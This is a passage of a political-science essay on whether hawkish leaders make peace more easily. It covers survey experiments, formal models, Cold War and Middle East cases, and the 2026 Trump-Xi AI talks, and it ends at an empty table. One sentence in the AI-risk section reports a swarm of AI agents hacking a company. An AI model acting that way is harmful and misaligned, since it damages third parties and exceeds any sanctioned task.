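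The stories also leave out the president's opponents, such as a senator who calls the withdrawal a surrender or a rival candidate who promises to reverse it. This helps in one respect. Nixon and Begin may have been protected largely because critics who would have attacked a dove stayed silent, and the historical cases can't separate the effect of that silence from trust in the leader. The invented presidents have no critics, so their ratings must reflect respondents' own views. The experiments are therefore the best evidence that some voters judge a hawk's peace policy more favourably than a dove's. They can't show how large the advantage would be once a campaign began, when a dove would probably face more attacks but might also have prominent hawks as allies.

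President Richards also gives something up before China has offered anything, unlike in most real diplomacy. The policy was unpopular even when a hawk chose it, whereas most Americans welcomed Nixon's planned visit to China, for which he conceded little at first. A dove might lose much less by signing an agreement in which both sides give something up from the start.

Respondents read the story once and rate the president within minutes, knowing almost nothing else about him. Trager and Vavreck defend using approval ratings on the grounds that the ratings are closely related to a president's chances of re-election. But voters also care about prices, jobs and much else, so a 23-point difference in a survey would not produce an equally large difference in votes. Begin was very popular after Camp David but only narrowly won the next election.

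Nearly all of this research is American. Blair and Schwartz describe two small Israeli studies, one of them with 80 university students, in which people preferred peace proposals from male negotiators. Neither study identified the negotiators' party or compared a peace proposal with keeping the existing policy, so the results may reflect a general preference for men or participants' guesses about party. Han and Chadefaux were still collecting answers in South Korea in January 2026, but their survey concerns North Korea's behaviour in 2018, so it won't show whether South Koreans prefer a hawk as peacemaker.

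American opinion of China has also changed since 2017, especially among the young. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a less military foreign policy, reports a Manhattan Institute survey of Republicans' views of China. Among those under 50, 45% saw it as a power to cooperate with and 24% as an adversary. Among those over 65, the figures were 18% and 67%. Younger voters who don't regard China as an enemy have less reason to ask why a president wants to work with it, so the hawk's advantage may be smaller among them. Testing this would require a new survey with enough young Republicans to compare.

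Approval ratings of real leaders do not show the same advantage. In *The Dove's Advantage*, a thesis covering 128 leaders from 31 countries between 1975 and 2018, Gillespie found that hawks gained no extra support by departing from their earlier aggressive positions. Leaders of every ideology received more support as they became more willing to compromise. The effect may be too weak to notice outside an experiment. But Gillespie's leaders, unlike President Richards, chose when to compromise. If hawks and doves both wait until the public is ready, both will look popular when they act, and the ratings will not show how much support a dove would have lost by acting sooner.

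## What the historical record of leaders shows

Approval ratings show how the public reacts when a leader compromises with a rival, but not how often hawks and doves compromise. Survey experiments don't show that either, because the researchers decide that the fictional President Richards will withdraw his troops, whereas a real hawk must be willing to do so. When Mattes and Weeks published their first experiment in 2019, they called the existing evidence for a hawk's advantage mixed. They reviewed the research on peace between rivals again in 2024, and Goldfien takes from that review the question of whether hawks or doves are "ultimately more likely to achieve peace", which he considers still open.

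The evidence suggests that hawks have the advantage with domestic audiences and doves have it abroad. Goldfien cites three survey experiments and two studies he classes as qualitative for the hawks' advantage, and two studies for the doves'. None of these studies counts how many hawks and doves in office ended a rivalry.

### A public that wants what it isn't getting

Nincic (1988), in *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Politics of Opposites*, argued that most Americans wanted a mixture of toughness and conciliation toward the Soviet Union, and worried most about whichever one the president was neglecting. They would therefore want a hawk to be more conciliatory and a dove to be tougher. This explanation differed from that of many Cold War writers, who thought that emotion drove American opinion of the Soviet Union and made it more volatile than official policy.

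Nincic relies on the usual assumption in economics that people value something more when they have less of it. Suppose a president has ten units of effort to divide between strength and conciliation, and the public's satisfaction is the square root of the first plus the square root of the second. A hawk who puts nine units into strength and one into conciliation scores 4, and moving one more unit to conciliation raises the score to 4.24. A dove with the opposite split also scores 4, but moving the last unit of strength to conciliation lowers the score to 3.16. The hawk keeps gaining only until the split is even, after which another unit of conciliation makes the public slightly less satisfied.

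This gives hawks an advantage because voters have already had plenty of toughness, even if no one infers anything from the hawks' change of mind. A dove who turns tough should benefit in the same way, and a hawk who has been conciliatory for several years should have little of the advantage left.

Nincic tested the idea by comparing changes in Americans' approval of how Carter and Reagan handled the Soviet Union with what each president was doing at the time. He used Harris polls for Carter and Gallup polls for Reagan. In 1978, for example, Carter cancelled a computer sale to the Soviet Union after the trials of two dissidents. In 1982 Reagan dismissed a Soviet offer on missiles as "pure propaganda". Goldfien counts Nincic's results as evidence that cooperation wins more support at home when a hawk pursues it.

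*American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a survey of polling from the period, fits part of this pattern. It found that the public tended to think Carter was too soft and was much happier, at least at first, with Reagan's harder line. So a hawk who replaces a dove may take office when voters most want toughness, and would then have little to gain from conciliation until their mood changes. That could help explain why Reagan's main agreement with Moscow came in his seventh year.

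Two presidents are a small sample, though, and approval of their Soviet policies also depended on what the Soviets did. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 would have made Americans want a tougher policy under any president, and Gorbachev would have made conciliation look more attractive even under a Democrat.

### The price of an offer that the rival ignores

Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, studied what happens to leaders who offer cooperation to a rival and get none in return. Using event history analysis on data from 1950 to 1990, he estimated how leaders' conduct affected their risk of losing office at each point in their tenure. He found strong evidence that leaders whose cooperation went unreturned were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line.

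He calls the first group doves and the second hawks, but he sorts leaders by what they did rather than by their earlier reputation. Under his definition, Begin would have been a dove if he had offered to return Sinai and Sadat had ignored him. The result therefore can't show whether a hawkish reputation softens the punishment, but it suggests that the punishment Mattes and Weeks found in their experiment also occurs in real politics.

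Political weakness could also lead to peace offers, rather than result from them. A leader with a failing economy and a restless party has good reason to look for savings on defence, and may then lose office because of the economy. The comparison is less reliable because leaders don't make their offers at random.

In *Scare Tactics*, Colaresi later suggested why leaders can find it so hard to abandon a rivalry. The book's main idea is "rivalry outbidding", in which politicians who benefit from public fear add to the pressure not to give in to the enemy. A hawk in office has an obvious defence, because the politicians best placed to outbid are often in the hawk's own party. Begin was only partly protected, because Likud rebels went on to help found a party to his right.

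### Why a rival may help a dove

A rival deciding whether to reciprocate an offer may consider who would govern next. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a dove with a hawkish opposition has unusual bargaining power, because the rival may concede more now to keep the dove in office.

An invented example shows how large the concession might be. Two states bargain twice over something worth 100, and one of them holds an election between the rounds. The rival can get 60 from a dove but only 30 from a hawk. If the rival insists on 60 in the first round, the dove has a 50% chance of winning the election, so the rival expects 45 in the second round. If accepting less raises the dove's chance to 80%, the rival expects 54. Because of this 9-point difference, the rival will give up any amount below 9 in the first round to help the dove win.

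If the opposition were as dovish as the government, the rival would get 60 later whoever won, so it would have no reason to be generous. If a hawk held office and the doves were in opposition, the rival would lose twice by making a concession, once in the deal itself and again by keeping the hawk in power. Nixon was arguing against this sort of calculation when he urged Gorbachev in 1986 not to wait for a more dovish president.

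Clare reports evidence that doves are more likely than hawks to extract critical concessions from adversaries. He attributes their success to leverage, not to being more conciliatory. Schultz's model also predicts that doves will be better at getting a rival to cooperate in the short run, but because a hard-line rival may behave well for a while in order to cheat a dove later. Both explanations predict that doves will win more concessions, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to check whether the rival kept its word after the dove was re-elected.

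If Clare is right, a dove may get a better offer than a hawk could, because the other side fears a hawkish successor. Voters who suspect a dove of accepting too little may therefore be mistaken. But the dove would struggle to win them over by saying that the other side was afraid of the dove's opponent.

### Choosing the moment

Goldfien's source on doves waiting for a comfortable lead in the polls is the political scientist James Kim's *Presidential Hawkishness, Domestic Popularity, and Diplomatic Normalization* (2024), an article about American presidents. Hawks have less need to wait because they expect to lose less support.

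Barack Obama is a partial exception. When he announced in December 2014 that the United States would restore diplomatic relations with Cuba, more Americans disapproved of his performance than approved. But his last midterm elections had just passed and he could not run for president again, so he had fewer votes to lose. Popularity may matter because it affects how much support a leader can risk losing, which also depends on how soon the next election is.

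The doves' careful timing distorts the record, and so does the proverb, because people remember agreements that surprised them. The table gives invented counts for 100 hawks and 100 doves, each leading a country with a serious rival.

| | Hawks | Doves |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried to make peace | 80 | 50 |
| Tried and failed | 8 | 30 |
| Succeeded and became famous for it | 9 | 4 |
| Succeeded, but few people remember | 3 | 16 |

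Among the 200 leaders, hawks succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts to make peace, and doves in 20 of 50. The thesis that hawks can sell a deal more easily concerns only this difference in success rates. Doves made more of the agreements overall, 20 out of 32, because they tried more often. Hawks made 9 of the 13 famous agreements, so someone who knows only those may conclude that peace requires a hawkish leader.

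Bill Clinton's normalisation of relations with Vietnam in July 1995 belongs in the bottom row. He had avoided military service in the Vietnam War, which made him an unlikely president to end the dispute that followed it. Senator John McCain, a Republican and a former prisoner of war in Hanoi, supported him. The policy lasted, but it did not give rise to a saying like "only Nixon could go to China".

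Hawks who tried to make peace and failed are just as easy to forget. Fidel Castro of Cuba and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran made unsuccessful overtures to the United States, as Deng Xiaoping of China did to India. Their failures count against the broad claim that hawks make the best peacemakers, but not against a theory about voters, because none of the three faced an election that an opposition party was free to win.

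### Why a complete list would not be enough

Even if a researcher found every peace attempt, including the forgotten ones, hawks and doves would still have tried under different conditions. Suppose hawks succeed 80% of the time in easy conditions and 50% in hard ones, while doves succeed 60% and 20% of the time. Hawks make 10 easy attempts and 20 hard ones, and succeed 18 times out of 30. Doves also make 30 attempts, but they are careful and try only in easy conditions, so they succeed 18 times too. The overall success rates are identical even though hawks do better in both kinds of condition.

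The record could instead overstate hawks' ability to make peace if they were the cautious ones and waited until the rival was nearly bankrupt. Researchers can address this by comparing hawks and doves who faced similar rivals with similar public support, but they then have to measure how promising each opportunity was before anyone knew the result.

Hawks and doves also come to power at different times. An article on The Journal of Politics' blog, *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, reports that changes of leader tend to bring in more hawkish leaders when an international crisis is likely. Hawks may therefore inherit the worst relationships with rivals. If so, a low rate of peacemaking among them would partly reflect those relationships, not just unwillingness to make peace.

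Doves can inherit an advantage in the same way. A policy of confrontation may lose support after years of failure and expense, and the leader who replaces it gets credit for a peace the country already wanted. A simple comparison of hawks and doves does not isolate the leader's contribution in either case. South Korea's experience also suggests that reputation explains only part of the public's response. Presidents Roh Moo-hyun and Moon Jae-in were both doves and made similar approaches to North Korea, but South Koreans responded to them quite differently.

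### Brandt, Rabin and Trump

Willy Brandt made peace as a dove and won an election afterwards. He survived a vote to remove him as chancellor in April 1972 by two votes, got his treaties with Moscow and Warsaw through parliament the next month, and led his party to its best result yet that November. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said the service had paid an opposition deputy to keep Brandt in office, which would be a more extreme version of what Clare argues. Brandt's label as a dove is also open to question, because he was known for standing firm against the communists as mayor of West Berlin when the Wall went up.

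Yitzhak Rabin is even harder to classify. He commanded Israel's army in the 1967 war and, as defence minister, led the crackdown on the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, but as prime minister he signed the first Oslo accord with the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993. *Tough Talk, Cheap Talk, and Babbling* (Fehrs 2008), a dissertation on why rivals attack democracies, classes Rabin's government as a united group of doves. It classes the Israeli government that Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 as a divided group of hawks, although Rabin's Labor Party led both governments.

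Whether the Oslo vote fits the thesis depends on whether Rabin counts as a hawk or a dove. The Knesset approved the accord by 61 votes to 50, a far narrower margin than Begin's 84 to 19. If Rabin was a dove, the difference fits the thesis, because Likud was now in opposition and voted mostly against. If he was a hawk, his thirty years of military credentials did not win over the people who, under the thesis, should have trusted them. He could also be called a hawk by record and a dove by party, in which case party seems to have mattered more to the legislators.

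Donald Trump had a hawkish reputation and was willing to meet Kim Jong-un, but he did not get an agreement to disarm. Before their first summit, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) warned in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* that a hawk who can sell a deal at home may be unwilling to make the concessions needed to reach one. They also doubted that Trump would gain much politically, because polarisation makes it hard for a president to win over the other party's voters and attention to foreign policy fades. Obama's boost from the killing of Osama bin Laden had lasted only a few weeks.

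Trump and Kim met three times in 2018 and 2019, in Singapore, in Hanoi and at the border between the two Koreas. The diplomacy ended without success in 2020. Smith (2024) reported in *Years After Historic Summits, Trump Faces an Emboldened North Korea* that by the time Trump won the presidency again, Kim had a larger missile arsenal and much closer relations with Russia. American voters and the Senate are difficult to blame for the failure, since the talks never produced a treaty for either to reject. Researchers would count three successes for a hawk if they measured success by summits held, but none if they measured it by disarmament.

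### Ability, willingness and the total

Trump's case suggests that a leader must be willing first to start talking and then to make concessions that the other side will accept. The hawk's advantage at home matters only after both steps. Suppose that 40% of hawks open negotiations, half of those reach terms, and 90% of the resulting agreements win approval at home. Hawks then deliver an approved agreement 18% of the time. If 60% of doves open negotiations, 60% of those reach terms, and half of the agreements win approval, doves also succeed 18% of the time. Hawks and doves make peace equally often in this example, even though the hawks' advantage in winning approval is 40 percentage points, larger than any survey experiment has found.

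Whether hawkish leaders make more agreements overall depends on how reluctant they are to seek them, and in American arms control they don't seem very reluctant. Between 1945 and 2017, each party held the White House for about 36 years. On Kreps and colleagues' list of major agreements, Republican presidents won approval for nine and Democrats for four. The list leaves out deals that avoided a ratification vote, and doves have more reason to prefer such deals. Adding Clinton's agreement with North Korea, Obama's with Iran and George W. Bush's with North Korea gives the Republicans ten and the Democrats six.

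Presidents did not have equal opportunities to make treaties, which may explain some of the hawks' apparent advantage. Carter had to negotiate with Leonid Brezhnev, while Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed some of the most important Republican treaties between 1987 and 1993, when Moscow was offering terms that no earlier president had seen.

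## Trump, Xi and the AI talks of 2026

Donald Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up at every meeting. The talks look like another case of a hawk dealing with a rival, since Trump had fought a trade war with China in each of his terms, though at least one American hawk denies that Trump is a hawk. The two governments also describe the results of the talks differently.

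### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump flew to Beijing in mid-May, the first visit to China by an American president since his own in 2017. AI got much less attention than expected, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trump's comments on the flight home suggested that he and Xi had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not talked about limits on chip exports. Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI. China then announced that the two governments would hold an AI dialogue, but gave no date, and Washington did not immediately confirm the plan.

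*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Chinese and American officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China was first to announce the dialogue, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used those meetings to press for a channel through which each government could contact the other about serious AI incidents.

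Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. Both establish the incident channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with another round by November.

The two governments' texts use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines that outperform people at everything, and said that the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

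Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but the visit produced no major breakthroughs, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

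In a speech on 10 November about the next round of talks, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target,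 but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, since it would describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute.

China's account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and always keep the technology under human control. Xinhua does not say that Trump agreed, and does not mention military uses. The two accounts are compatible, because Xi could have made a general appeal in a conversation that also covered weapons. But if Beijing regarded the military understanding as a commitment, it did not take an obvious opportunity to announce it.

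The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points and no reference to AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears neither in Xinhua's account nor in AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview.

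It is also unclear what the November round of the dialogue produced. Bessent had expected an exchange of testing methods, but neither his account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions one. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The table sorts the results by who reported them.

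| Meeting | Reported by both sides | Reported by one side only | Raised without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | An AI dialogue, with no date (China) | Shared safety standards |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | The name "super intelligence" (United States) | Further guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November | No new AI commitment | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (United States) | Xi's call for joint work on AI safety |

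### What Trump did not want to agree to

At the September meeting Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. He repeated the point in Shenzhen, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trump sounded more open at a press conference on 20 November. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Shen and Wang (2026) report that he said the two countries could establish safeguards together. But he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that he would keep limits on advanced chip exports to China. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the article, thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological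 advantage.

That reading fits everything Trump accepted. An incident channel doesn't slow down an American AI company, and neither does a rule that a human must approve a major attack. Limits on training larger models would, but neither government mentioned any in its account of the three meetings. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

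Trump's reluctance has two sources, distrust of agreements with China and dislike of regulating AI, whoever else signs up. Calling him a "hawk" tends to blur them. A dove on China could also dislike AI regulation, and a China hawk who feared the technology might want strict rules for both countries. In 2026 Trump was hugging Xi at airports while warning against regulation, so he seems to have objected more to the rules than to China as a partner.

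### What Biden had already agreed

Joe Biden discussed AI with Xi before Trump did. They agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on it, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On the same day Biden announced that he would quadruple the tariff on Chinese electric cars, to 100%.

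Presidents Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022. China's agreement had some value because it had been more reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces, but the two presidents set up no way to check that either was keeping the promise.

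If Bessent's account is right, Trump's understanding covers much more than Biden's, since most military operations don't involve nuclear weapons. Biden's is better documented because both sides described the commitment in nearly the same words. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi could have extended that commitment to Russia. Their declaration with Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention human control, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it set no timetable.

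Biden, a Democrat, therefore reached a narrow understanding with Xi on military AI two years before a Republican did. This refutes the claim that only a hawk can make a small agreement, but it is weaker evidence on whether hawks find it easier. When Biden met Xi in Lima, his party had just lost the election and he had nine weeks left in office. Like Barack Obama when he restored relations with Cuba, he acted when voters could no longer punish him.

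Biden is also an awkward example of a dove. His party had the more dovish reputation, but he kept most of Trump's first-term tariffs and in October 2022 imposed sweeping limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. On chips, he was tougher than Trump has been since. Judged by their policies, both presidents might count as hawks who reached similar agreements, in which case we could learn nothing about doves by comparing them.

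### Is Trump a China hawk?

Most of the evidence that Trump is a hawk on China comes from his first term. He put tariffs on more than $300 billion of Chinese goods a year, and his government restricted American sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In its 2017 national security strategy, his government accused China of trying to erode American security and prosperity. When he ran again in 2024, he talked of tariffs of 60% or more on Chinese goods. By April 2025 he had raised them to 145%, high enough to stop much of the trade.

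Trump also sought deals from the beginning. During his state visit to Beijing in 2017, American and Chinese companies signed agreements worth more than $250 billion, by the White House's count. The 145% tariffs lasted about a month before negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut them, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025).

China then used its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, to press for more. In a truce that autumn, China promised to lift its controls on them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The concessions the United States made in return included delaying until November 2026 a rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic'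 trade agreement with China*.

The main evidence against calling Trump a hawk is his policy on chip exports. In December 2025 he said that the American company Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind its best. CSIS called the decision a turning point in a policy of restriction that had lasted through several administrations. China gained little from it at first. By the May summit, reportedly no H200s had arrived because Beijing was restricting purchases, and in November Bessent still spoke of a shortage of Chinese orders.

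In *Slouching Toward Beijing*, written for the Ronald Reagan Institute, Dustin Walker concluded after the Beijing summit that Trump "is not a China hawk". He attributes the toughness of the first term largely to officials who used the opening Trump gave them. Most of them were absent from the second term, when Trump controlled policy more directly and it softened. Walker cites lower tariffs, weaker export controls, the chip sales, and a failure to enforce the law on the Chinese-owned app TikTok as evidence. He adds that Trump broke campaign promises to curtail visas for Chinese students and ban Chinese purchases of American farmland.

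Much of the disagreement is about what makes someone a hawk. Trump readily uses coercion, which makes him a hawk by the definition most of the research uses. But he seems to use it to get better terms, whereas Walker wants the United States to win its competition with China instead of settling for a truce. A leader can constantly threaten a rival without objecting to a deal with it. This matters for the thesis because voters learn from a hawk's proposal only if they think the hawk would normally refuse such a deal.

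Walker's judgement is weaker because he made it after Trump had been to Beijing. If every hawk who negotiates stops counting as a hawk, no hawk can ever make peace. Walker does claim that his judgement also held in Trump's first term, though, and the business deals of 2017 support him. Michael Goldfien judges leaders by what they believed before or soon after taking office. That rule would make Trump a hawk on trade but less clearly one on security, since he had also spent years praising Xi. Menachem Begin is a similar case, because he was a hawk on the West Bank but hardly one on Sinai.

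Voters' opinion of Trump matters more to the thesis than Walker's does. They may still remember the tariffs better than the chip licences, but each friendly meeting gives them a reason to revise their view, and Trump had three in seven months. A president loses a hawkish reputation quite fast by telling Xi "we are never going to have a problem", as Trump did in Shenzhen according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

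### Attacks from both parties

Democratic critics of the Beijing summit attacked Trump for conceding too much. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, published a report by the committee's minority staff, *President Trump's Trip to China*, that called the trip "a corruption tour disguised as diplomacy". The report objects that China made no promise to end unfair trade practices, and calculates that the $17 billion a year of farm purchases the White House announced was nearly 30% less than China had bought in 2024.

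On chips, the Democratic staff sound more hawkish than the president. They cite warnings from two senior military commanders about selling advanced AI chips to China, and reports that the government had cleared H200 sales worth up to $26 billion to at least ten Chinese firms. They also note that Trump's financial disclosures included a purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia stock, and that Nvidia's chief executive had donated to his White House ballroom.

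The accusation of self-interest could damage Trump's credibility even if it is unfair, because voters discount a hawk's proposal if they suspect he is making it for reasons other than its merits. Richard Nixon's opponents could accuse him of seeking television coverage before an election, but not of having a financial stake in the outcome.

Warren's party was freer to attack than the Democrats of 1971, who had been recommending an opening to China themselves. But her staff's report contains no objection to talking to China about AI safety, and it appeared four months before the two governments agreed on the channel. It shows that Democrats will attack a Republican for being too soft on China over trade and chips, where Trump had made concessions.

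Republican hawks had much the same complaints. In December 2025, days before Trump's announcement about the H200, Republican senators including Pete Ricketts and Tom Cotton joined Democrats in proposing to block such sales for 30 months. Walker urged Congress to stop further sales of advanced chips and to press the administration to deliver a delayed weapons package to Taiwan. He was especially unhappy that Trump had discussed those weapons with Xi and called them a "very good negotiating chip". Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States would not consult Beijing about arms sales.

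Walker also feared that Trump would delay tough measures to avoid spoiling the next summit, and there is some evidence for this. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for hacking American telephone networks, amid worries about the trade deal. But on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Xi still met Trump and welcomed him at the airport.

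This criticism is milder than the conservative revolt that Nixon faced. Walker hoped that Trump would "take inspiration from his first term", which suggests that Walker still expected to follow him. Republicans would probably have been much harsher on a Democratic president who had sold China the same chips and discussed Taiwan's weapons with Xi. If so, Trump does have part of the hawk's advantage, which is milder criticism from his own side. But that could be due to his hold on the party rather than a reputation as a China hawk.

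### Too cheap to be a test

The AI commitments of 2026 needed no approval from Congress, and neither Warren's staff nor Walker had any reason to fight them. Trump did not have to persuade a doubtful senator or risk an election over them, so nobody can tell how much his reputation would have helped him in such a fight.

Voters also learn little from these commitments, because a president who gives up so little by agreeing may do so even when the agreement isn't worthwhile. Suppose voters see a 40% chance that an AI hotline with China is worth having. They expect a hawkish president to agree to one 90% of the time if it is worthwhile and 80% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the hawk's agreement raises their estimate only to 43%. If a dove would agree 95% of the time when the hotline is worthwhile and 90% when it isn't, the dove's agreement raises the estimate to 41%. The estimate is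 therefore about two percentage points higher after a hawk agrees than after a dove does, compared with 38 points in the earlier example of a peace proposal that a hawk would seldom make by mistake.

Xi learns little for the same reason. In Kenneth Schultz's model, a hawk's offer shows that he is a moderate because a hard-liner would lose too much by making the same offer. A president who meant to exploit China at the first opportunity could still install a hotline, and might find it useful.

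George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chips, and that early results could build trust. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, thought the new working-level contacts might make the relationship more durable. The AI channel is a poor test of the thesis, but it could also build trust, because officials who have used it for a minor incident will know more about each other than they did in September.

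The episode does show that Trump was willing to meet Xi and to accept arrangements that left American companies free, just as he was willing to meet Kim Jong-un. By his own account, his wish to stay ahead held back a larger AI agreement in 2026. A hawkish reputation doesn't give a president a reason to sign a limit he doesn't want. The fourth meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, will mainly be about trade rather than AI, because Trump and Xi still have to complete their tariff cuts and decide what happens when the trade truce expires on 10 January.

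## Which leaders could sign an AI agreement with China

The AI commitments of 2026 required the United States to give up almost nothing. A more demanding agreement might cap the computing power that companies use to train a model, or forbid them to release one until outside inspectors have tested it. Neither Biden nor Trump signed anything like that with China. The formal models still give some idea of which leaders might, because their predictions depend on conditions that observers can check in advance: how bad an unrestrained race looks to the leader, how little the two sides trust each other, how much more the leader knows than voters, and whether anyone at home can block the deal.

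### How costly the race looks

In Schultz's model, a moderate hawk makes an offer only if continued conflict is bad enough. In the earlier example, an offer was worth 12 to the leader over two periods, so a leader who values conflict at more than 6 a period will not make one if nothing else changes.

A leader may expect to win an AI race, unlike a standoff at a border. Suppose winning is worth 12, losing is worth nothing, and a president gives the United States a 60% chance of winning. The race is then worth 7.2 per period, so the president has no reason to propose limits. If the same president comes to see a 10% chance of a disaster worth −20, the race is worth only about 4.5 and proposing them makes sense. Trump's remark that whoever wins this technology wins resembles the first calculation.

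Several events in 2026 made the second calculation more plausible. In April Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that can find unpatched flaws in every major operating system, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. By late September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Trump still opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A president's own view of the danger may therefore matter more than a reputation for toughness, which helps to sell a deal only if the president wants one.

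### Trust and information

In Schultz's account, a hawk has a special role only when trust is low, as it is between the United States and China. In a survey from late March 2026, 71% of Americans viewed China unfavourably, down from 83% in 2023, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). American officials also remember that Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands, where it later installed missiles.

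Presidents know things about AI that most voters don't. In May Bessent said that he expected a large jump in forthcoming models from Google and OpenAI, and that the government was consulting both companies about release dates. American models led on most tests of ability in June, but in a Pew Research Center (2026) survey that month, only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China. More people in each party thought China was ahead.

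A president may know little more than voters do about whether China would secretly break a limit on AI, which is the question that matters most for such a limit. Intelligence agencies can photograph a missile silo, but they may not know what a Chinese laboratory is running on its computers. A hawk's signature persuades voters because they assume the hawk has seen good evidence. If they suspect no such evidence exists, the signature should persuade them less, however tough the president's record is.

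### Two reputations

A president who signs an AI limit with China has a reputation on both China and AI regulation, and the agreement may fit one but not the other. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a China hawk who favours regulating AI. In 2025 he proposed cutting American AI development off from China and making companies submit advanced models for government testing. Senator Bernie Sanders has long warned against a new cold war with China. He also sponsored a bill to pause AI development, which most voters supported, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). If Sanders signed an AI limit with China as president, it would fit his reputation on both issues.

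A China hawk's signature is evidence that China will comply, while the signature of someone who dislikes regulation is evidence that the danger from AI is real. Suppose a limit on AI is worthwhile only if both are true, and voters start by giving each an independent 50% chance. To them, the limit then has a 25% chance of being worthwhile. If a China hawk's signature raises the chance of compliance to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 45%. A president with both reputations could raise it to 81% by also raising the chance that the danger is real to 90%.

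In 2026, though, the public needed little persuading about the danger. If voters already put the probability of danger at 80%, the China hawk's signature alone raises the limit from 40% to 72%, while a sceptic of regulation with no reputation on China can raise it only to 45%. A hawkish record on China should therefore be more useful with the general public. A record of opposing regulation would matter more to investors, AI companies and the legislators who listen to them.

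### Four presidents and three deals

The table applies the models to four types of president. One type, the dealmaker, uses threats to get better terms but has no reputation for refusing deals. Every entry is an inference from the models, not a finding about any real president.

| Type of president | Incident channel | Executive agreement on testing or limits | Ratified treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
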